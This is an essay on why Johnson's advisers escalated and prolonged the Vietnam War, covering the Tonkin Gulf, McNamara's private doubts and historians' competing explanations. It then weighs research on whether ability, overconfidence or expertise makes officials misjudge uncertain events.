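Herring found no optimism in Johnson's recorded calls of June and July 1965. Johnson expected one request for 150,000 men to lead to another, and told McNamara he did not believe the enemy would ever quit. Yet he seems never to have seriously considered leaving Vietnam, which he associated with cowardice. Francis Bator, a former aide, argued in an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Johnson led the country into "what he knew was quicksand" because he believed withdrawal would cost him the votes in Congress that he needed for civil rights, health care and the fight against poverty.

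If so, better advice about the war would not have changed the decision. Humphrey's objection was more relevant because he disputed how much political damage leaving would do. Some historians Herring describes also think Johnson could have won broad support for a settlement in 1965 if he had used his political skills to get one. Nobody can test this now, but Johnson excluded Humphrey and then decided without properly examining his argument.

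Johnson heard Ball's arguments but did not receive a full analysis of them. McNamara's staff worked out in detail the forces needed for escalation, while Ball wrote much of his case at night with a few assistants. No agency prepared an equally detailed plan for leaving. On July 21, Johnson had a troop schedule to compare with a proposal he had told Ball to present that afternoon.

### The reversal of March 1968

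After the Tet Offensive, Wheeler and Westmoreland asked for about 206,000 more troops. Johnson told Clifford, who was about to replace McNamara, to work out how to supply them. Clifford had supported the war in public since his warning of July 1965. He at first took the assignment as Johnson gave it, but then began to question the military leaders about the purpose of the request.

In *Foreign Affairs* in 1969, Clark Clifford described questioning the military about its request for more troops. Nobody could assure him that the extra men would be enough or tell him how many more might be necessary. He learned that the enemy could probably match the increase and that bombing alone would not end the war. The military had no plan for victory beyond wearing the enemy down until it gave up, and nobody could show him that the enemy's will had weakened. Ball and Johnson had asked some of the same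 questions in 1965, but Clifford asked them as secretary of defense, with almost three years of results to examine.

Clifford's first report, on March 4, recommended sending only about 22,000 men and avoided a decision on the rest. He then encouraged Johnson to consult the "Wise Men", a group of former officials and generals that included Acheson, Ball, McGeorge Bundy and Omar Bradley. In November 1967, after optimistic briefings, nearly all of them had told Johnson to stay on course.

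On the evening of March 25, 1968, the Wise Men, a group of senior advisers to President Johnson, heard from Philip Habib of the State Department, George Carver of the CIA and General DePuy, who all worked on the war every day. Habib said that real progress in South Vietnam might take five to ten years. DePuy reported that the enemy had lost 80,000 dead during Tet. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, asked how many enemy soldiers were wounded for each one killed and how many the enemy had left. By DePuy's figures, more of the enemy were dead or wounded than had been in the field, and Goldberg asked whom the Americans were still fighting.

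The next day most of the group advised Johnson to begin reducing America's part in the war. Acheson said the United States could not achieve its goals in the time the public would allow. Bradley, Taylor and a few others disagreed. Previous responsibility for the war does not fully explain the split. Bundy changed his mind even though he had helped design the bombing, while Taylor, who had also helped start the war, did not.

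Most of those who changed their advice still believed in containing communism. Tet had destroyed their confidence in official reports of progress, and the briefers no longer promised early success. The war was also straining the dollar and dividing the country, and some of the group thought this was harming the alliances the war was supposed to protect. Johnson was angry and could not understand what Carver and DePuy had said to change so many minds, so he had them repeat their briefings to him.

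## Did the advisers misjudge the war or understand it?

The Wise Men changed their advice in March 1968, after their briefers stopped promising early success. The failure of the men who had run the war since 1961 could be ironic in Niebuhr's sense if they too had trusted false promises, but not if they knew success was unlikely and went on anyway. Former officials began to argue about which was true while the war was still going on, and historians have continued the argument ever since.

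### Hopeful steps or a refusal to lose

Arthur Schlesinger gave the most forgiving account. In *The Bitter Heritage* (1967), he wrote that officials had reasonably expected each step into the war to be the last they would need. In his view, they had walked into a quagmire, and the result was a tragedy without villains. His best evidence comes from 1962, when Kennedy faced perhaps 15,000 insurgents and Saigon seemed to be making progress against them. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1971, Schlesinger pointed out that even the North Vietnamese had called 1962 "Diem's year".

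Schlesinger's account explains the period after 1963 much less well. McNamara's July 1965 request already allowed for further deployments, so he hardly thought it would be the last. Schlesinger had also worked for Kennedy, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in 1967 that he judged Kennedy far more gently than other presidents and had no serious criticism of American liberalism.

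Daniel Ellsberg called the quagmire a myth. As Time reported in 1971, he objected to any history that described "lies without liars". Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, proposed instead that presidents had been running a "stalemate machine". He inferred its rules from what they did:

1. Do not lose South Vietnam, or seem likely to, before the next election.
2. Unless the first rule requires it, avoid ten drastic steps, which range from bombing South Vietnam or Laos to using nuclear weapons.
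3. In a crisis, take only as many of these steps as will make defeat unlikely for the next six months.

A president who followed these rules would escalate only when defeat threatened, and then only enough to prevent it. Hanoi would match him, as the intelligence agencies kept predicting, and he would get a stalemate at a higher level of fighting. Ellsberg could also explain the optimism that Schlesinger remembered, which on his account was more a result of escalation than a cause. He thought that once a president had acted, the officials who carried out his orders began to believe their own hopeful public statements, and real euphoria followed.

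*The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (Ellsberg, 1999) describes the reasoning as a utility function with only two values, 0 for defeat and 1 for victory. Withdrawal means certain defeat, so it scores 0. A plan with one chance in ten of avoiding defeat scores 0.1, so it is better, whether it would kill a thousand people or a million. An official who thinks this way can still judge the odds realistically, and Bundy came close to doing so when he recommended bombing in February 1965.

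Ellsberg's claim about elections is his weakest. Johnson committed the army less than nine months after winning a landslide and more than three years before the next presidential election. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers, accused Ellsberg of exaggerating how much presidents cared about keeping their jobs. In The New York Review of Books in December 1971, Gelb recalled that Ellsberg himself had believed in the international stakes well into 1967.

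Gelb thought presidents continued the war mainly because they saw no acceptable alternative, and that this mattered more than promises of victory or expectations of defeat. He called the presidents "brakemen" who did the minimum needed to prevent a communist takeover of South Vietnam. They rejected the largest proposals, which were the only ones that came with a promise of victory. Johnson refused to let the Joint Chiefs bomb every target in North Vietnam within eight weeks or to let Westmoreland invade Laos and Cambodia.

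*Misadventure Revisited* (Betts, 1983) gives a similar example from 1967. Westmoreland and Wheeler told Johnson that the war would remain an indecisive "meat-grinder" at existing troop levels. They thought it could last three more years with another 95,000 men, or two with another 195,000. Johnson approved an increase of 55,000 men.

*The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) concluded that the policy had failed but the decision-making system had worked, because it sustained a commitment that six administrations shared. Sustaining a commitment is a low standard for judging a decision-making system. Gelb admitted that officials had never seriously debated the anti-communist "articles of faith" behind the commitment.

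He also conceded that the leaders had a hope that was "the product of disbelief". They could not imagine that a small, poor country had no breaking point. Schlesinger replied that this was not so far from his own view, and he had a point, because an official can know that he has no plan for winning and still be overconfident that the other side will quit.

Morton Halperin, who had supervised Gelb at the Pentagon, tried to settle the argument in January 1972. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he listed beliefs that Schlesinger, Ellsberg and Gelb all attributed to the leaders. The leaders thought that no step they authorized would bring a military victory, but that Hanoi would eventually relent if the United States showed enough determination. They also thought losing South Vietnam would endanger American security and cause a political backlash at home.

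Halperin then asked which belief would have had to change for the policy to change. Schlesinger said it was the belief that Hanoi would relent. Ellsberg said it was the fear of a backlash, and Gelb said it was both that fear and the belief that South Vietnam was vital. Halperin sided with Gelb, because most of the officials responsible still thought the war had been right even after Hanoi had not relented when expected. But Clark Clifford's change of mind in 1968 suggests that the belief about Hanoi mattered too.

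### Johnson's reasons at home

Larry Berman's *Planning a Tragedy* (1982) argues that Johnson used the debates of July 1965 to build support for a decision he had already made, and that he wanted to protect the Great Society, his program of social legislation. In *No Good Choices* (2007), Bator supports this by pointing out that Johnson accepted most of the troops Westmoreland wanted but dropped the tax increase, the reserve call-up, the televised speech and a new vote in Congress. Johnson announced the troops at a midday press conference, along with a Supreme Court nomination, and said this did "not imply any change in policy whatsoever".

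The documents suggest that Johnson misled the country to protect his domestic program. On July 17, Vance cabled that Johnson believed a large budget request would "kill" the program. Two days later, Bundy gave Johnson five reasons for not asking Congress for the full cost of the war, including that the request would help the program's opponents. Johnson told him to rewrite the paper without that reason. Bator admits that the evidence is circumstantial, but a president misleading the country for this reason would be unlikely to put it in writing.

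Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson could have left Vietnam and kept his domestic program, because Democrats had large majorities and many respected senators and columnists would have defended a withdrawal. Bator, who is fond of Johnson, thinks Logevall is much too sure. He counts twenty southern senators and fourteen conservative Republicans, enough to block a bill, and notes that Logevall's index has no entry for voting rights or Medicare. Bundy told Logevall that Johnson was inventive enough to leave without wrecking the Great Society, but wrote in a private 1995 note that Johnson's whole legislative program had been at risk.

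Nobody can prove what Congress would have done, but the timing counts somewhat against Bator. Johnson still had many bills to pass, but he signed two of the most important within days of his announcement, Medicare on July 30 and the Voting Rights Act on August 6. He then kept enlarging the war for two more years. Neither historian thinks Johnson was fooled about the odds. On July 2, he told McNamara by telephone, "we know it's going to be bad."

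### The Tonkin Gulf

H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) blames the war largely on deceit. He argues that Johnson and McNamara misled Congress and the public about what they were doing, and that the Joint Chiefs let them. The events of August 1964 are a good test of this argument.

On August 2, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer that was collecting electronic intelligence off their coast. On the night of August 4, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. Johnson ordered air strikes within hours and asked Congress to authorize force. The resolution passed on August 7, by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

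Ellsberg started work at the Pentagon on August 4 and read the cables as they came in. The commander on the scene soon warned that bad weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, and suggested a full review before any further action. In *Secrets*, Ellsberg (2002) recalls that an attack seemed less and less likely over the next few days. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that there had been no second attack.

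On August 6, McNamara told senators in a closed hearing that the Navy had "played absolutely no part in" any South Vietnamese raids on the North and had not known of any. But the Pentagon ran the raids, and McNamara had discussed them with Johnson by telephone on August 3, a few days after boats on the raids shelled two North Vietnamese islands. Ellsberg writes that officials insisted the raids could not count as American provocations, though Senator Wayne Morse challenged them. According to The New York Times, planes had also apparently bombed North Vietnamese villages near Laos on August 1 and 2. The Pentagon had held a list of targets and a draft of the resolution since May.

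McNamara's statement about the raids was a lie or very close to one, which supports McMaster. Officials' belief in the second attack looks more like self-deception, because they had intercepted messages that seemed to confirm it and were ready to believe them. Johnson was also thinking about Congress. Shortly before the air strikes, he called his chief lobbyist to ask whether bombing would "kill" his anti-poverty bill or help it.

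Johnson does not seem to have tricked Congress into approving a ground war he had already planned. William Fulbright, who managed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in the Senate, told his colleagues that a large land army was the last thing they would want, though the wording did not rule one out. In a call on July 2, 1965, Johnson reminded McNamara that when they asked for the resolution, "we had no intention of committing this many ground troops", but he then relied on it as authority for sending them.

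McMaster shows how Johnson got the war past Congress, but this does not explain why he wanted to fight. Johnson was also fairly open about his main aim. Betts points out that when Johnson promised in October 1964 not to send American boys to do what Asian boys should do, he said in the same speech that he would not let communists swallow up independent nations in the East.

### Three larger charges

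The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that the officials had deceived themselves before they deceived others. In "Lying in Politics" (The New York Review of Books, November 1971), she wrote that the intelligence reports were remarkably accurate, but that officials had made nearly every decision as if the reports did not exist. She also wrote that most of the lies were meant for Americans. In the Tonkin Gulf incident, for example, the enemy knew the facts but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did not.

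Arendt thought Johnson's officials "did not judge, they calculated". Their real goal, she thought, was an image of American power. They were so sure they could manage opinion that they assumed the public believed them, and they stopped caring what was true. In her account they deceived themselves before they had convinced the public, unlike the sentry in a medieval story who gave a false alarm as a joke and ran to the walls himself after everyone else had believed it.

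Arendt's best example is Rostow's argument that Hanoi would fear for its factories, which began as a guess by Bernard Fall and which Rostow treated as fact. She is less fair to McNaughton and McNamara, who repeatedly recorded the bad news in their memos. She had read only the paperback selection from the Pentagon Papers, and Gelb complained that it left out much of senior officials' pessimism. Enthoven's analysts, who calculated more than anyone, also did the most to show that attrition could not work.

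In "The Responsibility of Intellectuals" (1967), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that scholars have a duty to expose official lies. He accused the advisers around Kennedy and Johnson of using their claim to expertise to protect a brutal policy from criticism, a more serious charge than self-deception. After reading the Pentagon Papers, Chomsky (1972) concluded in *Vietnam* that every administration had acted on the principle that the United States must impose and defend a non-communist government, whatever the Vietnamese wanted.

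Ellsberg's Senate testimony of May 1970 supports him. Ellsberg said officials knew that no Saigon government had the support of most of its people. The official aim from March 1964 was "an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam", and the Joint Chiefs quoted these words against any proposal for a coalition. Few officials asked whether they had a right to impose such a government, because they thought it was necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the idealists' belief that they were protecting Vietnamese freedom.

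But Chomsky's principle does not explain the size of the war, since Eisenhower held to it with several hundred advisers and Johnson with half a million troops. Arendt also suspected an imperial plan but found little sign of one in the documents. McNamara wrote in 1964 that the United States did not require South Vietnam to serve as a base or join a Western alliance.

Mark Moyar defends the war that Chomsky condemned. In *Triumph Forsaken*, he argues that the domino theory was sound and that Diem was a capable leader. He also thinks Johnson could have cut the supply routes through Laos or invaded the North at acceptable risk. If he is right, the advisers were too timid and lost a winnable war because they feared China and a larger conflict. His case is strongest for 1962, when the Viet Cong were in real trouble.

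Moyar's argument also depends on several uncertain things going well at once. China had about 170,000 troops in North Vietnam at the peak in 1967, so an invasion could have led to the war with China that Johnson feared. Cutting the routes through Laos would have hurt Hanoi badly, but it would not have given Saigon a government that villagers wanted to defend.

### McNamara's doubts

In late November 1965, McNamara told reporters in Saigon that the United States had "stopped losing the war", though he expected it to be long. This was true, but it left out his private doubts about winning. Betts reports McNamara's estimate that 600,000 American troops might be needed by 1967 and that even these would "not guarantee success". On December 18, he told Johnson that the chance of a military solution was between one in three and one in two.

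According to Philip and William Taubman's *McNamara at War* (2025), McNamara concluded that the war was unwinnable only weeks after urging Johnson to send the army, but failed to urge withdrawal for the next two and a half years. The book draws on a secret diary by his chief Vietnam aide, according to William Taubman Books. The Spectator's *Did Robert McNamara know Vietnam was unwinnable?* quotes him telling an aide that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it".

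McNamara used milder language than "unwinnable" with Johnson. After his trip to Vietnam in October 1966, he wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that he was "a little less pessimistic" in one respect, since American troops had prevented a Viet Cong victory. He still hoped that a stalemate would lead to talks. Ellsberg, who flew home with him from that trip, remembered him saying on the plane that the situation had become worse. A few minutes after landing, McNamara told reporters that he was encouraged.

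In May 1967, McNamara tried to limit the war by first expanding the bombing slightly. Rostow reported on May 15, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967), that McNamara wanted to attack Hanoi's main power plant as soon as possible. McNamara could then tell the Joint Chiefs that the planes had hit every significant target around Hanoi and Haiphong, which would make it easier to limit the bombing afterward. American planes struck the plant on May 19.

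In a long memorandum of the same date, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara (1967) opposed Westmoreland's latest troop request. He warned that granting it in full would mean calling up the reserves, adding half a million people to the armed forces, spending about $10 billion more in the next budget year, and facing irresistible pressure to fight in Cambodia and Laos. He proposed to send no more than 30,000 men and to bomb mainly the southern part of North Vietnam. He thought the United States had already contained China, and he was troubled by the sight of a superpower "killing or seriously injuring a thousand non-combatants a week".

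Apart from Ball's papers, McNamara's proposal was the most serious challenge to the war from any of the seven advisers, but it still called for a smaller war rather than a withdrawal. In July, after another visit to Saigon, he joined Johnson and Westmoreland in denying to reporters that the war was a stalemate. According to an aide's notes, he told Johnson privately that the existing program could win. He may have regained some hope, or he may have told the president what he wanted to hear.

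In August 1967 Defense Secretary McNamara told a Senate committee that bombing could not win the war. In November he sent Johnson what EBSCO calls a more drastic proposal to change course. Johnson did not answer it, and later that month he announced that McNamara would leave for the World Bank. About 17,700 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in 1966 and 1967, while the public heard few of McNamara's doubts.

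In his memoir, *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara wrote that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong", but that their error was one "not of values and intentions but of judgment and capabilities". This is close to Niebuhr's idea of irony, and it is also the kindest verdict McNamara could have given himself. A *New York Times* editorial dismissed the book as "stale tears, three decades late". Louis Sarris, who wrote the State Department report that McNamara had objected to in 1963, rejected McNamara's complaint that the government had lacked experts.

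McNamara's editor, Peter Osnos, has argued that McNamara was doing his duty to the president as he understood it. Publishers Weekly's *LBJ and McNamara* finds this unconvincing and calls the memoir a "self-serving apologia". Publishers Weekly's *McNamara at War* (2025) is a little more sympathetic, noting that Johnson would probably have fired McNamara if he had argued harder. But if McNamara expected Johnson to ignore him, he had little to lose by being fired. Santel (2025), in *McNamara at War*, admires McNamara's late confession because so few officials make one, while Begović (2026) has no sympathy for the torments of McNamara, who died peacefully at 93.

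The Strategist's *What Robert McNamara learned from the war* quotes McNamara's later advice that before each operation "there should be a paper on how to get out". This lesson came directly from his own omission of such a paper in July 1965.

### Which advisers knew, and when

No single explanation fits all seven men, and McNamara moves from one to another.

| Adviser and period | What he thought | What it fits |
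|---|---|---|
| Taylor, 1961–63 | The odds were good and the strategic hamlets were basically sound. | Overconfidence |
| McNamara, 1962 to autumn 1963 | Most Americans could leave by the end of 1965. | Overconfidence |
| Rostow, 1961–68 | Pressure on the North would work. | Overconfidence throughout |
| McNaughton, 1964–67 | Defeat was likely, and its effects needed managing. | Pessimism and a refusal to lose |
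| Bundy, 1965 | Defeat was near without bombing, but the American team was excellent. | Mostly pessimism and a refusal to lose |
| McNamara, July 1965 | A large army had "a good chance" of bringing a settlement. | Some of both |
| McNamara, late 1965 to 1968 | A military victory was unlikely. | Pessimism and a refusal to lose |
| Rusk, 1964–68 | The outcome was uncertain, but the United States had to persist. | A refusal to lose |
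| Ball, 1964–66 | A larger war would probably fail. | Neither |

Bundy changed position quickly in 1965. On June 30, according to Bator, he told McNamara that the plan for a large ground war was "rash to the point of folly". Three weeks later, he argued against Ball's proposal to leave Vietnam. Rusk was more consistent. According to The New York Review of Books, he told senators in 1966 that he would be misleading them if he claimed to know "where, when, and how" the war would end.

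Niebuhr's condition for irony, that the people responsible must not see the defect, best fits the years up to the autumn of 1963. Taylor, Rostow and McNamara believed in their methods and in the reports from Saigon, and they did not see how one was distorting the other. By 1965 most of the advisers knew that the odds were poor, but the condition still held in part because they overestimated how much American persistence could achieve. Rusk later admitted that he had expected Hanoi to give way sooner and the American public to hold out longer.

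McNamara's misjudgment did not last as long. By May 1967 he saw much of what was wrong. Niebuhr had expected someone who recognized such errors either to give up the pretension behind them or to cling to it. McNamara did both to some degree. He argued privately for limiting the war, but he defended it in public and kept running it until February 1968.

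## Does ability make people and teams more prone to such errors?

McNamara's career shows that a gifted man can do great harm, but the failure of one brilliant team cannot show that brilliance makes failure more likely. Showing that would require comparing how often able and ordinary teams fail at equally difficult tasks. Many of Halberstam's readers nonetheless conclude that gifted people are especially dangerous in power.

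### Counting only the failures

Suppose that 300 able teams and 100 ordinary teams each manage one foreign crisis, with these invented results:

| Teams | Succeeded | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 able | 240 | 60 | 20% |
| 100 ordinary | 60 | 40 | 40% |

The able teams failed half as often as the ordinary ones, but a historian who studied only the 100 failures would find able teams behind 60 of them and might decide that talent was the problem. If only 10 of the ordinary teams had failed, the same 60 failures would mean that able teams failed twice as often as ordinary ones. Telling these cases apart requires counting the successes and the ordinary teams as well. This is harder to do from books, because more writers cover the downfall of famous men than the mistakes of unremarkable cabinets.

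Even a full count can mislead if governments give their ablest people the hardest problems. Suppose instead that the able teams handle 200 hard crises and 100 easy ones, and fail in 70 of the hard ones and 5 of the easy ones. The ordinary teams handle 10 hard crises and 90 easy ones, and fail in 5 of the hard ones and 9 of the easy ones. The able teams fail 25 percent of the time overall and the ordinary teams only 14 percent, although the able teams fail less often in both hard crises (35 percent against 50) and easy ones (5 percent against 10). Vietnam was a hard problem, and the French had already lost a war there.

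According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years scoring experts' political forecasts, said, "There are no control groups in history."

### Three crises, many of the same men

The Kennedy administration comes closest to providing one. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, armed and trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to start a revolt against Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. In October 1962 many of the same officials advised Kennedy after a spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

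Janis, in *Groupthink*, rejected stupidity as an explanation for the Bay of Pigs and called the membership of the groups that handled the invasion and the Cuban missile crisis "essentially the same". This slightly overstates the overlap. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy took part in both decisions, but Allen Dulles, the CIA director who had promoted the invasion, left in 1961. The 1962 group also included Taylor, Ball and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally.

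| | Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Missile crisis, 1962 | Vietnam, 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The CIA presented and defended its own plan. | Separate groups drafted rival plans and criticized each other's. | Officials compared options but made no detailed plan for leaving. |
| Feedback | The exiles lost within three days. | Soviet ships stopped or turned back on the first day of the blockade. | Unclear signs came in over months and years. |
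| Time pressure | Moderate, since the CIA feared that delay would help Castro. | Severe, since Soviet crews were preparing the missiles for use. | Moderate, since Saigon seemed close to collapse but the debate lasted more than a year. |
| Reversibility | Kennedy could cancel until the exiles landed. | Kennedy could lift the blockade or go on to an air strike. | Each deployment made withdrawal harder. |

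In 1961 Kennedy asked skeptical questions, but he let CIA representatives answer each one before anyone else could discuss it. At the most important meeting, Kennedy polled the group but skipped Arthur Schlesinger, who had sent him a memorandum against the invasion. Rusk did not tell the group that Bowles, Hilsman and Edward Murrow, who ran the government's information agency, also objected. In 1962 Kennedy at first favored an air strike, but he gave his advisers most of a week to argue in secret and stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely.

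The advisers did best in their most urgent crisis, over the missiles in Cuba, so haste does not explain which of their decisions went badly. Whether they could get feedback and change course explains more. Kennedy could see within days whether the blockade was working, photographs would show whether the missiles had gone, and he could still have bombed Cuba if the blockade had failed. Schelling and McNaughton tried to think of an equally visible test of success for the bombing of North Vietnam and could not.

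The comparison has limits, partly because the good result in 1962 owed something to luck. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, or that a submarine the Navy was forcing to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo. Janis may also have given procedure too much credit. Kramer's *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* concludes that politics explains Kennedy's choices in 1961 and Johnson's on Vietnam better than groupthink does. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compares the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Kennedy's handling of Vietnam, and finds poorer procedure where there were more signs of groupthink. But it covers only three cases, and anyone who looks for such signs already knows how each crisis ended.

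Still, the advisers' ability can hardly have fallen, risen and fallen again between 1961 and 1965, so it does not explain why one decision turned out so much better than the others. Success may even have done some harm, since Cyrus Vance later recalled that he and his colleagues had seen force applied gradually work in the Cuban missile crisis and expected it to work in Vietnam.

### Ability

People call an official brilliant for reasoning well, sounding certain, knowing a subject deeply or attending elite schools. These qualities affect judgment differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

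Most research on reasoning ability suggests that it makes people better judges of uncertain events. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a tournament where volunteers forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reported the same link among 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events over two years. These volunteers were already above average in intelligence, which makes the result more relevant to Washington, where the candidates for a job are usually all bright and differ only in how bright they are.

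A link of this kind could still come from something else, such as wealth or schooling. Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, tried to rule this out in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025). He compared 3,946 people's estimates of their chances of living to certain ages with official life tables. All were over fifty and lived in England. According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), the 2.5 percent with the lowest IQ scores made errors more than twice as large as the 2.5 percent with the highest. Dawson also found the link when he compared people by genetic variants associated with intelligence, which parents pass on more or less at random. This supports the view that ability itself improves judgment, though estimating one's own life span is much simpler than predicting what Ho Chi Minh would do.

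*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that accounts for 75 percent of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. Two skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence: revising beliefs correctly on new evidence, and paying attention to base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Kennedy used a base rate, though from only one case, when he reminded his advisers in November 1961 how much the French had spent in Vietnam without success.

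The best-known evidence on the other side concerns the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think that others are more biased than they are. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies in which people who scored higher on tests of ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. *The New Yorker* reported this as proof that smart people are more prone to bias. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a correction posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and his colleagues wrote that most biases become weaker as ability rises.

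An able person may therefore be right to think he is less biased than average. But in these two studies ability generally gave little protection against the biases tested, so the abler participants' extra trust in themselves was mostly unjustified. Such self-trust resembles what Niebuhr called wisdom that does not know its limits. It could also explain why an adviser listens less to critics, though the researchers did not test that.

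In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a small table of results that was easy to misread, because the larger number and the larger proportion pointed to opposite conclusions. When people were told the table came from a trial of a skin cream, those who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When they were told the same figures concerned gun control, their answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan argued that people who can check the arithmetic do so mainly when they dislike the obvious answer.

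Other researchers have had trouble repeating this last result. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, who published their plan in advance, did not find it. For *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans to read data about immigration. Political views again affected the answers, but the most numerate people were no more divided than the rest. However, a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether an earlier study reporting such a failure had really repeated the experiment. On balance, clever people do bend evidence toward their politics, but it is doubtful that they do it more than others. Białek and colleagues similarly found that skill with numbers made no difference to whether people put more money into a failing project.

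Ability can still help someone defend a mistake. Townsend Hoopes, a senior Air Force official under Johnson, accused Rostow of "instant rationalization", meaning that he picked scraps of good news from each report to support his optimism. A less clever man might have found fewer. But Enthoven's analysts were just as clever, and they used their skill to show that attrition could not work.

### Confidence

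The evidence that officials are overconfident is much stronger. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studied 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending military colleges. They made about 63,000 judgments of how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. When they called a statement 90 percent likely, it was true only 58 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

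The researcher scored them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who answers "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. An official who says 90 percent but is right 58 percent of the time scores

*0.58 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.42 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.35*

If he had lowered his stated confidence to 58 percent, he would have scored about 0.24 without knowing anything more. The officials scored 0.28 on average, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering "50 percent" every time.

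These officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. Their rank and experience had neither removed their overconfidence nor clearly increased it. Surveys record quick impressions rather than careful work, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts too cautious. Political experts fall somewhere between the officials and the analysts. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when his experts thought an event was 90 percent likely, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

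The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever possibility they were asked about. For example, half of them might estimate the probability that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the probability that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. Planning for Vietnam in 1964 went wrong in a similar way. According to Janis, some officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would get Hanoi to negotiate. When asked what would happen if it didn't, they said another four weeks would be enough. They did not seriously consider the possibility that bombing would fail.

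Overconfidence can also make people more aggressive. For *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues had volunteers play leaders of rival countries. Most players expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The volunteers were not statesmen and the stakes were not real, so the experiment shows how overconfidence could lead to war but not how often it has. A computer simulation in *Fortune Favours the Bold* found that overconfidence can even benefit states, because bold states sometimes make gains that careful states never attempt.

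Governments may select for confidence while trying to select for ability. Tetlock notes that a television producer will prefer an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who thinks little will change, though the second is usually the better forecaster. Kennedy's recruiters did much the same when they chose men who impressed them in conversation. They also chose men with unusually successful careers, which usually depend partly on luck. Someone who has been both skilled and lucky may attribute all his success to skill and expect the same results in a harder job.

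Humility, by contrast, is associated with accuracy. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) measured the traits of 35 people in Berkeley who forecast real events without AI. Their willingness to admit they might be wrong correlated with error at −0.66, compared with about −0.45 for reasoning ability. Among people who could consult an AI model, ability did not predict accuracy. The study was a small pilot, and participants worked in teams of three, so their results were not fully independent.

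Overconfidence also seems easier to reduce than most faults. In the NATO survey, some randomly chosen officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), but they would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

### Knowledge of the field

Tetlock's findings are less favorable to specialists than Halberstam's account. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions. The Long Now Foundation's figure of 28,000 probably counts questions rather than the three probabilities each expert gave in answer. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing,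 keeping or gaining strength. Tetlock then checked whether events happened as often as the experts expected, and whether the experts gave higher odds to the events that did happen.

The experts had an average of twelve years' experience, and most had doctorates. Their forecasts were far more accurate than those of a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better than a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue were more accurate than the experts. Such a formula would have worked well in July 1965, when the war had been getting worse for two years but McNamara still expected a larger army to help.

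The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their subject. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were more accurate and changed their minds more quickly. When new evidence should have shifted a belief by 20 percentage points, foxes shifted theirs by about 12 and hedgehogs by about 4. Rostow, who trusted the same theory of pressure on the North for most of a decade, looks like a hedgehog, though the label is easy to apply now that we know he was wrong.

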